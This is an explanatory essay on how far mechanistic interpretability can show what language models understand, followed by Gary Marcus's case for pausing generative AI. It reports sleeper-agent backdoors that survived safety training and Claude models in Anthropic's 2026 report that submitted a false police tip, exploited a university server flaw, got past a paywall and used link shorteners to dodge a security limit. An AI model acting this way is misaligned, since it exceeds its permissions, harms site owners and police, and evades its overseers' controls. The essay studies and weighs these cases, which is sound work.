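Thoroughly examining the inside of one neural network is enough to show that a network can learn a rule instead of storing examples. Deciding whether to trust a model with hospital patients takes much more evidence, because the hospital needs to know how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried. Knowing how the model adds two numbers is almost no help in predicting that.

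### Understanding as seeing connections

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Wittgenstein called this "seeing connections". Someone may know, as separate facts, that most coasts have two high tides a day, that high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day, and that tides are largest around the new and full Moon. A person who understands the tides sees how these facts follow from the positions of the Moon and the Sun. The idea fits functional understanding well, because someone who sees the connections can work out what would change if the Moon moved.

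One account distinguishes three kinds of understanding by what a model connects. *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages. Another feature responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to code that draws an eye.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. A layer can store a fact in the weights that link two features. For example, when the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, those weights can increase the activity of the feature for San Francisco, which later layers can use to answer a question about where the bridge is. Such links stay fixed after training, but the network that learned Othello also updated its representation of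 the board after every move. A version trained on random legal moves relied mostly on the squares that made its next move legal, while a version trained on expert games also relied on distant squares, as a good player would.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. The main example is the small network that learned modular addition, which replaced memorised sums with one method that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz don't count every general procedure as principled understanding. For example, many models contain a circuit that makes "Jordan" more likely after "Michael" if "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in the text. The circuit works on any name, and even on random tokens, but it only copies a pattern and doesn't explain any facts.

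### When a pattern represents something

All three kinds depend on the claim that patterns inside a model represent things. A sceptic can object by pointing to climate models. No variable in a climate model stands for a jet stream, but jet streams appear in the simulated winds, and a well-designed classifier could find them there. Nobody would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams. Likewise, finding the Othello board inside a network might not show that the network understands Othello.

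Beckmann and Queloz therefore use three criteria to separate a representation from a mere correlate:

1. The pattern plays a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.
2. The system uses the pattern in a way that explains why it succeeds at the task.
3. The pattern can be wrong.

A causal effect alone would be too weak a criterion, because a large random disturbance also changes what a model writes. The Othello network meets the stronger requirement that a model use what it represents, because when researchers altered the represented board, the network's predictions changed to match. The board was also easy to read with a linear probe, which was not guaranteed. Beckmann and Queloz add that the patterns for neighbouring squares are similar, but caution that the probing method may produce some of this similarity.

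An internal pattern can be in error only if there is a standard it can fail to meet. One proposal is that training supplies this standard. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping allowed animals with hearts to survive, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at that function. Similarly, training preserves an internal pattern because of how it helps the model make good predictions. If a pattern's function is to track white discs, it is in error when it is active for a black one.

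These criteria are useful but fairly easy to meet. A spam filter trained on labelled emails has an internal score that causes its decisions, explains its successes and is sometimes wrong, but few people would say it understands email. The case for understanding therefore depends more on how extensively a model connects what it represents than on whether it represents anything.

### General methods that a model may not use

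A model can have a general method and still answer by a cruder one. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one set of features responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes several sports more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Both sets support the same answer here, but in other cases a model's mechanisms support different answers. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments, and other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible. The plausibility mechanisms can outweigh the logical circuit. One model was less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises (all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions) than a valid argument with plausible ones (all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits).

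Other work suggests that the general and specialised parts of a model can be partly separated. Merullo and colleagues compared weights that affect predictions on many kinds of text with weights that matter only in particular cases. When they removed the specialised weights, the model became worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically.

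Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that we can't tell, even from broad success, whether a model relied on a unifying principle or many shortcuts. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice a bad one and override it, and they look for fewer and simpler principles. This contrast is less clear for newer models, because most of the evidence for the committee picture comes from single steps of older or smaller models, and a model that writes a chain of thought can check its first answer. Beckmann and Queloz also describe models as much better at applying principles learned in training than at discovering new ones during a task, but the proofs of autumn 2026 have made that judgement out of date in mathematics.

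### How much depends on the definition

Someone could accept every measurement of a network and still deny that it understands. Searle could agree that a network adds by rotation and say that the numbers mean nothing to it. A less demanding critic could say that understanding modular addition includes recognising it in a new setting, such as the hours on a clock or the days of the week, which a network trained only on sums can't do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should examine its own concepts and assumptions as well as the models. "Understanding" is a clear example, because the choice of definition can decide whether a network understands before anyone looks inside it.

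The objection is right about the word "understanding", but it doesn't change the findings. The network correctly answers sums it never saw, using a method that researchers can describe and disrupt. People can also test for understanding defined as a grasp of connections, since a system with such a grasp should handle new cases. A definition that made no difference to what the system could do would do little to help someone decide whether to rely on it.

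Even the description of a mechanism can change. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. One team explained the networks' method in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative. A third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. Because these networks were tiny and their task had an exact definition, explanations of how a chatbot handles questions about medicine will probably need more revision.

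The best cases are also hard to generalise from. Beckmann and Queloz call the Othello network a "fruit fly" experiment because its world is small and nothing in it is hidden. Biologists learned a lot about human genes from fruit flies, but they had to check which findings carried over to humans. The published cases may also be unusually tidy, since researchers are more likely to pursue and report circuits they can understand. So there is strong evidence that prediction can produce general methods, but much weaker evidence about how often a large model uses one.

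No interpretability finding of this kind settles whether a model is conscious. The criteria for representation concern what a pattern does, and a system could meet them all whether or not it felt anything. A feature for grief might help a model write a good letter of condolence without the model feeling any grief. Interpretability could still be relevant, because it can show whether a model has a structure that a particular theory of consciousness requires. But it can't show which theory is right, and philosophers and scientists disagree about that.

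### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

People can want to see inside a model without caring whether it understands anything. The best-known case for looking inside models is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in April 2025. Amodei says that developers grow models more than they build them, because they set the conditions for training but don't design the mechanisms that result.

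He traces several practical problems to this. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive them, because they can only test what it does, and a deceptive model could lie when asked about its intentions. They discover jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules, only by trying them. Banks can't use models for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation.

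Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problem through further training, and scan it again. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic had an earlier and somewhat more modest target, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei wanted to move fast because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before interpretability was ready.

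Amodei also says in the essay that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3% of the concepts, or closer to 1% excluding features that stayed inactive when researchers tested them.

His most relevant evidence is an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and the result doesn't show that they needed the tools to find it.

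### Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of its safety goals. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promised that by October 1 its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as the company intends, would include interpretability findings. It also promised to test its methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave.

In an October 19 update, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included evidence from it. The company had also used deliberately misaligned models to challenge its arguments that its models were safe, but less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. The update doesn't mention the 2027 target.

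Regular use of interpretability methods in assessments is real progress from the experiments Amodei described. It shows that Anthropic finds the methods helpful, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss. The most direct way to measure that is to test the methods on models with known faults, and Anthropic did less of this than it had planned.

### Whether the project is misguided

A month after Amodei's essay, the online publication AI Frontiers carried a reply by Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. It argues that a language model is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation has to be at least a billion times smaller. Most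 of what it leaves out will be rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to interpretability's poor record. Researchers used *saliency maps* to highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers filled layers of the network with random values, so they could reveal little about what the network had learned. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and the team's explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

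The argument about size is convincing against the hope for a short and complete explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a search for one particular fault, just as a doctor can find a broken bone without a theory of the whole body. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept a similar point. They note that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, and they recommend *representation engineering*, which starts with patterns across many neurons. Researchers might, for example, find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it.

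Hendrycks has himself worked on this alternative, representation engineering, and it differs less from the work he criticises than the essay suggests. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also a pattern across many neurons, and researchers changed Claude's behaviour by strengthening it. Representation engineering has similar weaknesses. Barez and colleagues report that patterns taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. The claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" was too strong even in 2025, given what researchers had learned about how networks compute, though it was closer to the truth about proven gains in safety.

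Some interpretability researchers support a position between these two. The hope of detecting deception from a model's internal activity rests on a reasonable intuition that a model can write whatever its testers want to read, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. This is a good reason to distrust tests that look only at output, but it doesn't make the internal methods reliable, since they have large errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything.

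Imperfect methods can still be valuable together. Suppose ordinary tests miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and an internal check misses one 30% of the time. If the two fail independently, both will miss it only 6% of the time. If the models that fool the tests also tend to fool the internal check, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the check adds nothing. Interpretability is therefore most useful when it fails in different cases from other methods. But even 6% is far too high if one missed model could cause a catastrophe.

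### Incomplete explanations, scale and control

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives the most up-to-date account of interpretability's limits. Researchers may correctly identify one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it, so it is much easier to show that something is present in a model than that it is absent.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would recognise it on sight, then the team would find nothing 70% of the time if the circuit existed and 100% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7, which makes the report only weak evidence that the model has no such circuit. Someone who had thought the circuit 20% likely to exist should now think it about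 15% likely.

In practice, the evidence may be even weaker, because researchers often study a simplified replacement for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The replacement may produce similar results in a different way, so a mechanism missing from it could still exist in the model. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that researchers can't interpret with the available tools, particularly if developers train it in response to what researchers find with those tools.

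Scale is another obstacle. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token, while a deceptive plan might span thousands. Training one kind of replacement network for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that current methods fall far short of explaining everything these models do.

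Researchers may be able to explain a behaviour without being able to control it. If they disable the part of a network that produces it, other parts may take over. Detecting a problem may not be enough to remove it either. In the "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training the models on examples meant to provoke it often made them better at hiding it. In later work, researchers used simple probes of a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered.

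Detection would still be valuable in such a case, because a company could stop the model before the code reached anyone. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and a probe that detects it may not detect deception that arises on its own. Barez and colleagues say many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". In one test, AI agents that audit other models had a tool for putting internal activity into words, and it brought no clear benefit.

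### Reasons for optimism

The interpretability company Goodfire expects these limits to recede. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Biologists have learned a great deal about cells and brains with much worse access. Networks also seem to organise what they learn in ways that people can recognise. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

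Goodfire's other reasons concern the field itself. In 2025 it guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so the results so far came from a small effort. It also expected AI systems to take over the tedious work of labelling a model's parts, which would let the research keep up as models grow.

Researchers' access is the best of these reasons, because it lets them test an explanation directly. Automation has begun, with AI agents writing descriptions of individual neurons, but someone still has to check those descriptions, and millions of correct labels would not by themselves reveal how the parts work together. The field's small size is a good reason to invest in it but is little indication of how soon it will succeed. Goodfire, whose business depends on interpretability, admits that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's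 behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

### What would be convincing

Researchers who already know what a model did can usually find some internal activity that seems to explain it. It is much harder to say in advance what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the usefulness of an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions on new inputs:

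$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

To measure how much an explanation of a model's mechanism helps people predict its answers, we have to subtract the accuracy they reach without it. If people predict the answers correctly 70% of the time from the model's past behaviour and 72% of the time with the explanation, the explanation may be true but has added very little.

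To test whether a chatbot understands the tides, researchers could look for the activity in the model that represents how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, then write down how its answers should change if they altered that value from about 27 days to ten. The model should then say that high tide comes more than two and a half hours later each day, instead of fifty minutes. This should hold across languages and wordings, and changing unrelated activity should not have the same effect. A model that relied on remembered phrases would probably still write "fifty minutes". If researchers could also predict which questions would make the model fall back on those phrases, they would have shown that they understood the model, as well as something about what it understands.

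Trusting a model to be free of serious faults would take a larger test. An independent group could prepare many models, some with hidden faults and some without, and give them to two teams of auditors, only one of which could look inside. Both teams would submit their verdicts before learning which models had faults. If the team with internal access found the fault in each of 59 faulty models, people could be 95% confident that it detects more than 95% of such faults. To be equally confident that it detects more than 99%, they would need it to find the fault in each of 299. Its verdicts on the models without faults would show how often it raised false alarms, and comparing the two teams' results would show whether looking inside had helped.

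Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so auditors would also have to make predictions about real models before release. Goodfire cites a missed opportunity from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but the problem became clear only when users reported it. If a team had examined the update beforehand, named the fault and listed the kinds of conversation in which it would appear, that would have been much better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards.

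## Gary Marcus's case for pausing generative AI

Gary Marcus thinks AI companies should stop releasing systems like ChatGPT and Claude until they can show that the systems are reliable. He is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and probably the best-known critic of language models. In 2014 he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought two years later. His case for a pause grew out of a technical claim he has made in various forms since the 1990s, that neural networks pick up regularities in their training data but often miss the rules behind them.

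### From even numbers to earthquakes

In work from the late 1990s, which he expanded in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus trained a small network to repeat numbers written in binary. Every training example was an even number, so it ended in 0. The network learned to repeat new even numbers, but given an odd number such as 1111, it tended to output 1110. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output is always the same as the input. The network didn't learn that rule, because training adjusted the connections to each output digit separately. The last digit had been 0 in every example, so the network learned to write 0 there whatever the input. Marcus argued that it lacked *variables*, placeholders that let a rule such as "repeat x" apply to any x at all.

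Babies seem to do something similar. In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues reported an experiment in which seven-month-olds heard two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga". Afterwards the babies listened longer to new sentences with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones with the old pattern, such as "wo fe wo". They had not heard these syllables before, so they had apparently learned the pattern itself.

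Modern language models don't have this weakness in its original form. The circuit that makes "Jordan" more likely after "Michael" also works on random tokens, which comes close to "repeat x". Marcus's criticism has broadened as the networks have improved. In 2012, when networks with many layers were starting to win image-recognition contests, he wrote in *The New Yorker* that researchers had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily reach the moon. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) recalls the remark as an early example of the warnings Marcus has given ever since.

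Today he argues that a language model approximates the way people use language but has no stable model of the world it writes about. He uses *world model* to mean a lasting record of the things in some part of the world. A system updates this record as those things change and consults it before answering. An ordinary chess program keeps such a record of the position of every piece, so it never moves a bishop through a pawn. A language model can state the rules of chess correctly and still make an illegal move.

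A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so the false ones can sound just as certain. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) describes a response he got from Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The response stated with certainty that a 5.6-magnitude earthquake had struck Billings, Montana, on February 10, but no such earthquake had occurred.

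The network that learned Othello refutes the strongest version of Marcus's claim, that models keep no such records, because it kept a record of the board, though an imperfect one. A weaker version, that models' records are unstable and limited, is more plausible.

### What he would build instead

In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus wrote an essay for *The New York Times* urging the industry to borrow from cognitive science. He wanted systems that maintain explicit world models and have some built-in knowledge of basics such as time, space and causation. He also recommended *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with conventional software that applies exact rules to symbols.

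AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is a good example of the combination. Given a geometry problem, its rule-based program derives everything that follows from the known facts. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests adding a point or a line to the diagram, and the program tries again. Every step of the finished proof comes from the program, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from mathematical olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10.

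A tutor on the tides could work similarly. A language model would turn the pupil's question into a calculation, and a program would do it using a stored value for how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. If someone changed that value, every answer that depended on it would change.

This design suits geometry and the tides, whose rules people can write down, but most conversation is about subjects whose rules nobody has written down. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades recording common sense as logical statements and never came close to the range of a modern chatbot. Marcus wants systems that learn much of this knowledge for themselves, but AlphaGeometry does little to show how they would do so in fields without exact rules.

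### The argument for a pause

Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful but reckless and hard to control. He asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs before any wide release, and for an agency that would monitor AI products afterwards and could recall them. He also wanted the government to fund research on AI that can reason about what it is doing.

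Three years later he had lost faith in the government. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, calls for a public boycott of AI that generates text, images and other content, as a last resort if nothing else makes developers pause. Together with his interviews, the essay supports this argument:

1. Language models converse so fluently that people credit them with intelligence they don't have, and trust them too much.
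2. Because people trust these models, they give them more power to act, for example by connecting them to the internet.
3. The models are often right but sometimes badly wrong, and nobody can predict when.
4. Developers have no serious plan for making the models trustworthy, and governments aren't forcing them to produce one.
5. Unpredictable systems with that much power could cause a catastrophe.
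6. Developers should therefore stop building such systems, or at least stop deploying them, until they can ensure that the systems are reliable and trustworthy.

Marcus bases his claim that developers have no plan on what people inside the companies have written. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, says the company doesn't yet know how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Marcus concedes that some of these warnings may be marketing.

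Marcus does not think AI will wipe out humanity, because people are too widespread, diverse and resilient. He worries about catastrophes short of extinction, such as epidemics from AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or worsens, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He says his "p(doom) is low" but his "p(dystopia) is high". In early October he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He also said that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough. He had made the same point about self-regulation a few days earlier in a PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

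### What would end the pause

Marcus opposes a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, and would let development resume once the companies "get their house in order". He wants to pause what he calls *incorrigible AI*, meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values. In practice this means generative AI built on language models. Search engines and route planners could continue as before. He also wants developers to stop giving incorrigible systems access to the internet.

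The condition in Marcus's 2026 essay is that AI be reliable and trustworthy. It doesn't require that models understand the world or that people understand how models work. Marcus does care whether models understand the world. In 2022 he objected that the measures on which larger models kept improving had not captured "genuine comprehension", and he expects reliable AI to need something like it. But he treats comprehension as a means to reliability, so a model that was reliable without it would still meet his condition.

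He comes closest to demanding the second kind when he criticises the White House for allowing GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that does part of its reasoning outside natural language. He says it "reduces monitorability (hence likely increases risk)", so here too his concern is safety, not scientific knowledge for its own sake. The open letter he and many others signed in March 2023 did complain that not even developers could understand their systems, but it listed this alongside their inability to predict or control them.

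Reliability alone would not remove every danger Marcus lists. Someone designing a pathogen would get more help from a model that followed instructions perfectly than from one that made mistakes. "Trustworthiness" therefore has to include refusing such requests as well as getting answers right. A company could meet one requirement without the other, and Marcus does not explain how to measure either.

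### Whether fluency is what gives models power

Marcus blames misplaced trust on people's habit of seeing humanlike minds in machines. *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calls this the "gullibility gap". In the interview with Lichtenberg, he says it leads people to treat chatbots as companions and overestimate how close the technology is to solving its problems. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's experiment offers some support, because people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent followed its supposed advice more often without becoming more accurate.

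Fluency is a weaker explanation for why models have so much power to act. The people who connected them to the internet were mostly engineers who knew what a language model was and had seen one fail. They did it because a model that can search, fill in forms and run code is far more useful than one that can only talk. But Marcus's argument does not depend on the psychological explanation. If companies give models power because it makes them useful and competitors are doing the same, an unreliable model can do just as much harm with that power.

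### Claude on real websites

A month after the boycott essay, Anthropic published evidence of the behaviour Marcus was worried about. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

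In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes what Claude wrote on July 18: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude named the street given on the page, left the name and contact details blank, and submitted the form.

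Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in the week of the report, more than eleven weeks after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

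This illustrates Marcus's technical claim almost perfectly. People who send tips to the police often write that they saw someone matching the description, so the sentence was likely to appear on that form. It was also false, and it referred to a description that did not exist. But the task may explain part of the mistake. A person testing web forms for a job might also invent an entry if she thought the form was a dummy. Anthropic found that Claude generally submitted forms it shouldn't have when its instructions were ambiguous or when a faulty set-up kept it from using dummy forms. A person would still be much more likely to realise that a form for a murder inquiry shouldn't be used for testing.

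The other cases in the report look quite different:

- When a public tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude found a flaw in a script on the university's server that let it run commands there, and used it to run the tool.
- Claude Mythos 5 needed public data that a state agency provided only for a fee. From an archived copy of the agency's website, it learned that the public dashboard gave every visitor an access token. It requested a token and queried the database without paying.
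- Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of the web addresses they could open. Anthropic had set the limit to block certain kinds of attack.

Getting past the paywall this way took more than stringing together likely phrases. Claude had to work out how the agency's site handled access and apply that knowledge to a goal, which is functional understanding of websites. But it lacked restraint. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", where Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

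These cases support Marcus's claim that the models don't reliably do what their developers want. They fit less well with his view that the problem is unreliability rather than machines being "too smart". A less capable model would have reported the error and given up. The false tip came from a small, older model, while the cleverest workarounds came from stronger ones. Greater capability may therefore replace one kind of failure with another, though there are too few cases to be sure.

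Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad as these four.

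That doesn't mean the risk is four in 481 million. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Claude to review them, and some of those may have been false alarms. Anthropic's first search also missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This applied a temporary version of one of Marcus's demands to the company's own tests. Anthropic also built software to detect and block such behaviour. The software blocked every case in the report, but this is weak evidence that it will catch new ones, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The White House began requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents,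 according to news coverage that Slashdot quotes. The requirement partly answers Marcus's complaint that the government was doing nothing, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

### His record on scaling

Marcus's critics often point to his forecasts. In March 2022, he argued in "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that making models larger would not keep improving them indefinitely. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better than its predecessors. In February 2025, Marcus wrote that "pure scaling has failed" to produce artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He thought giving models more time to reason would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI.

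Marcus had made an exception to that judgement for mathematics and coding. Without the exception, anyone who relied on the judgement would have been astonished by the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Programs can check answers in those two fields, so developers can produce huge amounts of verified training data. Marcus expected this approach to work badly in the "open-ended real world". Epoch AI's tests of professional work suggest that he was too pessimistic there as well, though the models were weakest at judging relevance and importance, which no program can check.

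His financial forecast has done no better so far. In the same article, he told readers to expect a major correction in AI investment, "possibly soon". Twenty months later, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) still described an economic collapse as something that might happen.

Marcus replies that he was talking about pure scaling, and that the companies have since added much more. In July 2025 he argued that reasoning models such as o3 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they do better when they can write and run ordinary code. He is right that the industry no longer relies on size alone. A system that finds a proof and has the program Lean check it is roughly the kind of hybrid he recommended. But the language model has to come up with the proof, since Lean only accepts or rejects it. The reply also makes his forecast very hard to refute, because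 almost any improvement involves something besides size.

These errors weaken the case for a pause less than they might seem to. A critic who underestimates what models can do will also tend to underestimate the damage they can do when they go wrong. Marcus now calls the models "often spectacularly correct" but at other times "bafflingly wrong", and his case for a pause depends only on the second claim. Still, the progress means that a pause would involve giving up more. His October list of harms includes fake pornography, phishing, disinformation and the use of artists' work without permission. He weighs these against the experience of friends who have got a lot out of generative AI, mainly for coding, and concludes that it would not be hard to argue that the technology has been a net detriment. A fair comparison would also count the advances in mathematics and physics.

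### Determinism and reliability

Marcus proposes making determinism "the central mission" if nobody can make language models reliable. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. He observes that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software safely.

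The comparison supports Marcus's case less than it seems to. Since 2019, Google has used BERT, the early language model that exploited the word "not", to help interpret search queries, and many recommendation engines are neural networks too. These systems also have little opportunity to hack anything, because they only return lists of results. Conventional software with more power to act has often caused harm. In 2005, Google released a program that sped up browsing by opening links before users clicked them. On some sites it opened links marked "delete" and erased people's data. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

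Determinism also doesn't guarantee reliability. A language model at temperature zero is nearly deterministic, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed Apple's larger puzzles at that setting. If Claude had been deterministic, it would have sent the police the same false tip every time it was given that page with those instructions.

A program can also use chance and be extremely reliable. The standard way to test whether a very large number is prime is to pick other numbers at random and use each for a separate check. A number that is not prime passes any one check with a probability of at most one in four, so the chance that it passes forty is at most

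$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{40} \approx 8 \times 10^{-25}.$$

Banks and browsers depend on methods like this to create the keys that protect messages.

Randomness makes a language model harder to test, so Anthropic has Claude complete each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. If an unwanted action occurs in one run out of 1,000, then 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance of revealing it, but if it occurs in one out of 100,000, the chance is about 1%. Anthropic attributes persistent unwanted behavior to training rather than randomness. It says that when training rewards a workaround, the model learns that workarounds succeed and may use them elsewhere. A deterministic system could learn the same habit.

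Marcus's case would be stronger if he asked for software whose behaviour people can predict and correct. Once engineers at Google knew their program was opening "delete" links, they could find the rule responsible and change it. Developers who discover that Claude evades restrictions have to retrain it and then test whether it still does, because there is no line of code they can check to make sure.

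### Whether reliability requires understanding

A pocket calculator can be reliable without understanding anything because its designers knew in advance every kind of problem it would face. A general assistant gets requests that no designer foresaw, so it has to work out what matters in each new case, and functional understanding lets it do that. Haiku 4.5 would not have needed a rule about police forms if it had understood what a tip in a murder inquiry is for. Marcus is therefore probably right that a *general* assistant can't be reliable without a good deal of understanding, though it may not need the kind of explicit world model he favours.

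However, a model can understand a task and still be unreliable. Claude understood the state agency's website well enough to avoid the fee, and understanding websites better would only have helped it do so again. Reliability in such cases depends on how the model tends to use what it knows, which developers have to train and test separately.

People may not need to understand a system to establish that it is reliable. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane and his colleagues worked it out in 1971. Regulators still approve drugs whose mechanism is unclear if trials show they are safe and effective. When Marcus asked the Senate for a review like the one for drugs, he was asking for this kind of evidence.

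Testing alone becomes very demanding when a failure could be catastrophic. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million tasks without a failure. If people gave that model a hundred million tasks a day, it could still fail almost a hundred times daily. The tests would also have to resemble real use. This is harder for an assistant than for a drug, because users keep finding new things to ask and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. If researchers knew how the model produced its answers, they could predict which untested cases were likely to have similar results, and they would need fewer trials.

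Marcus doesn't say what failure rate would be low enough, or for which uses. No system can be guaranteed never to fail, so a pause "until reliability and trustworthiness can be ensured" could, taken literally, last indefinitely. His 2023 proposal is easier to apply because a reviewer can judge whether a particular product is safe enough for a particular purpose. For example, a reviewer could approve a model that drafts letters for a person to check but reject one that submits forms to government websites by itself.

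## The wider argument for slowing down, and the objections to it

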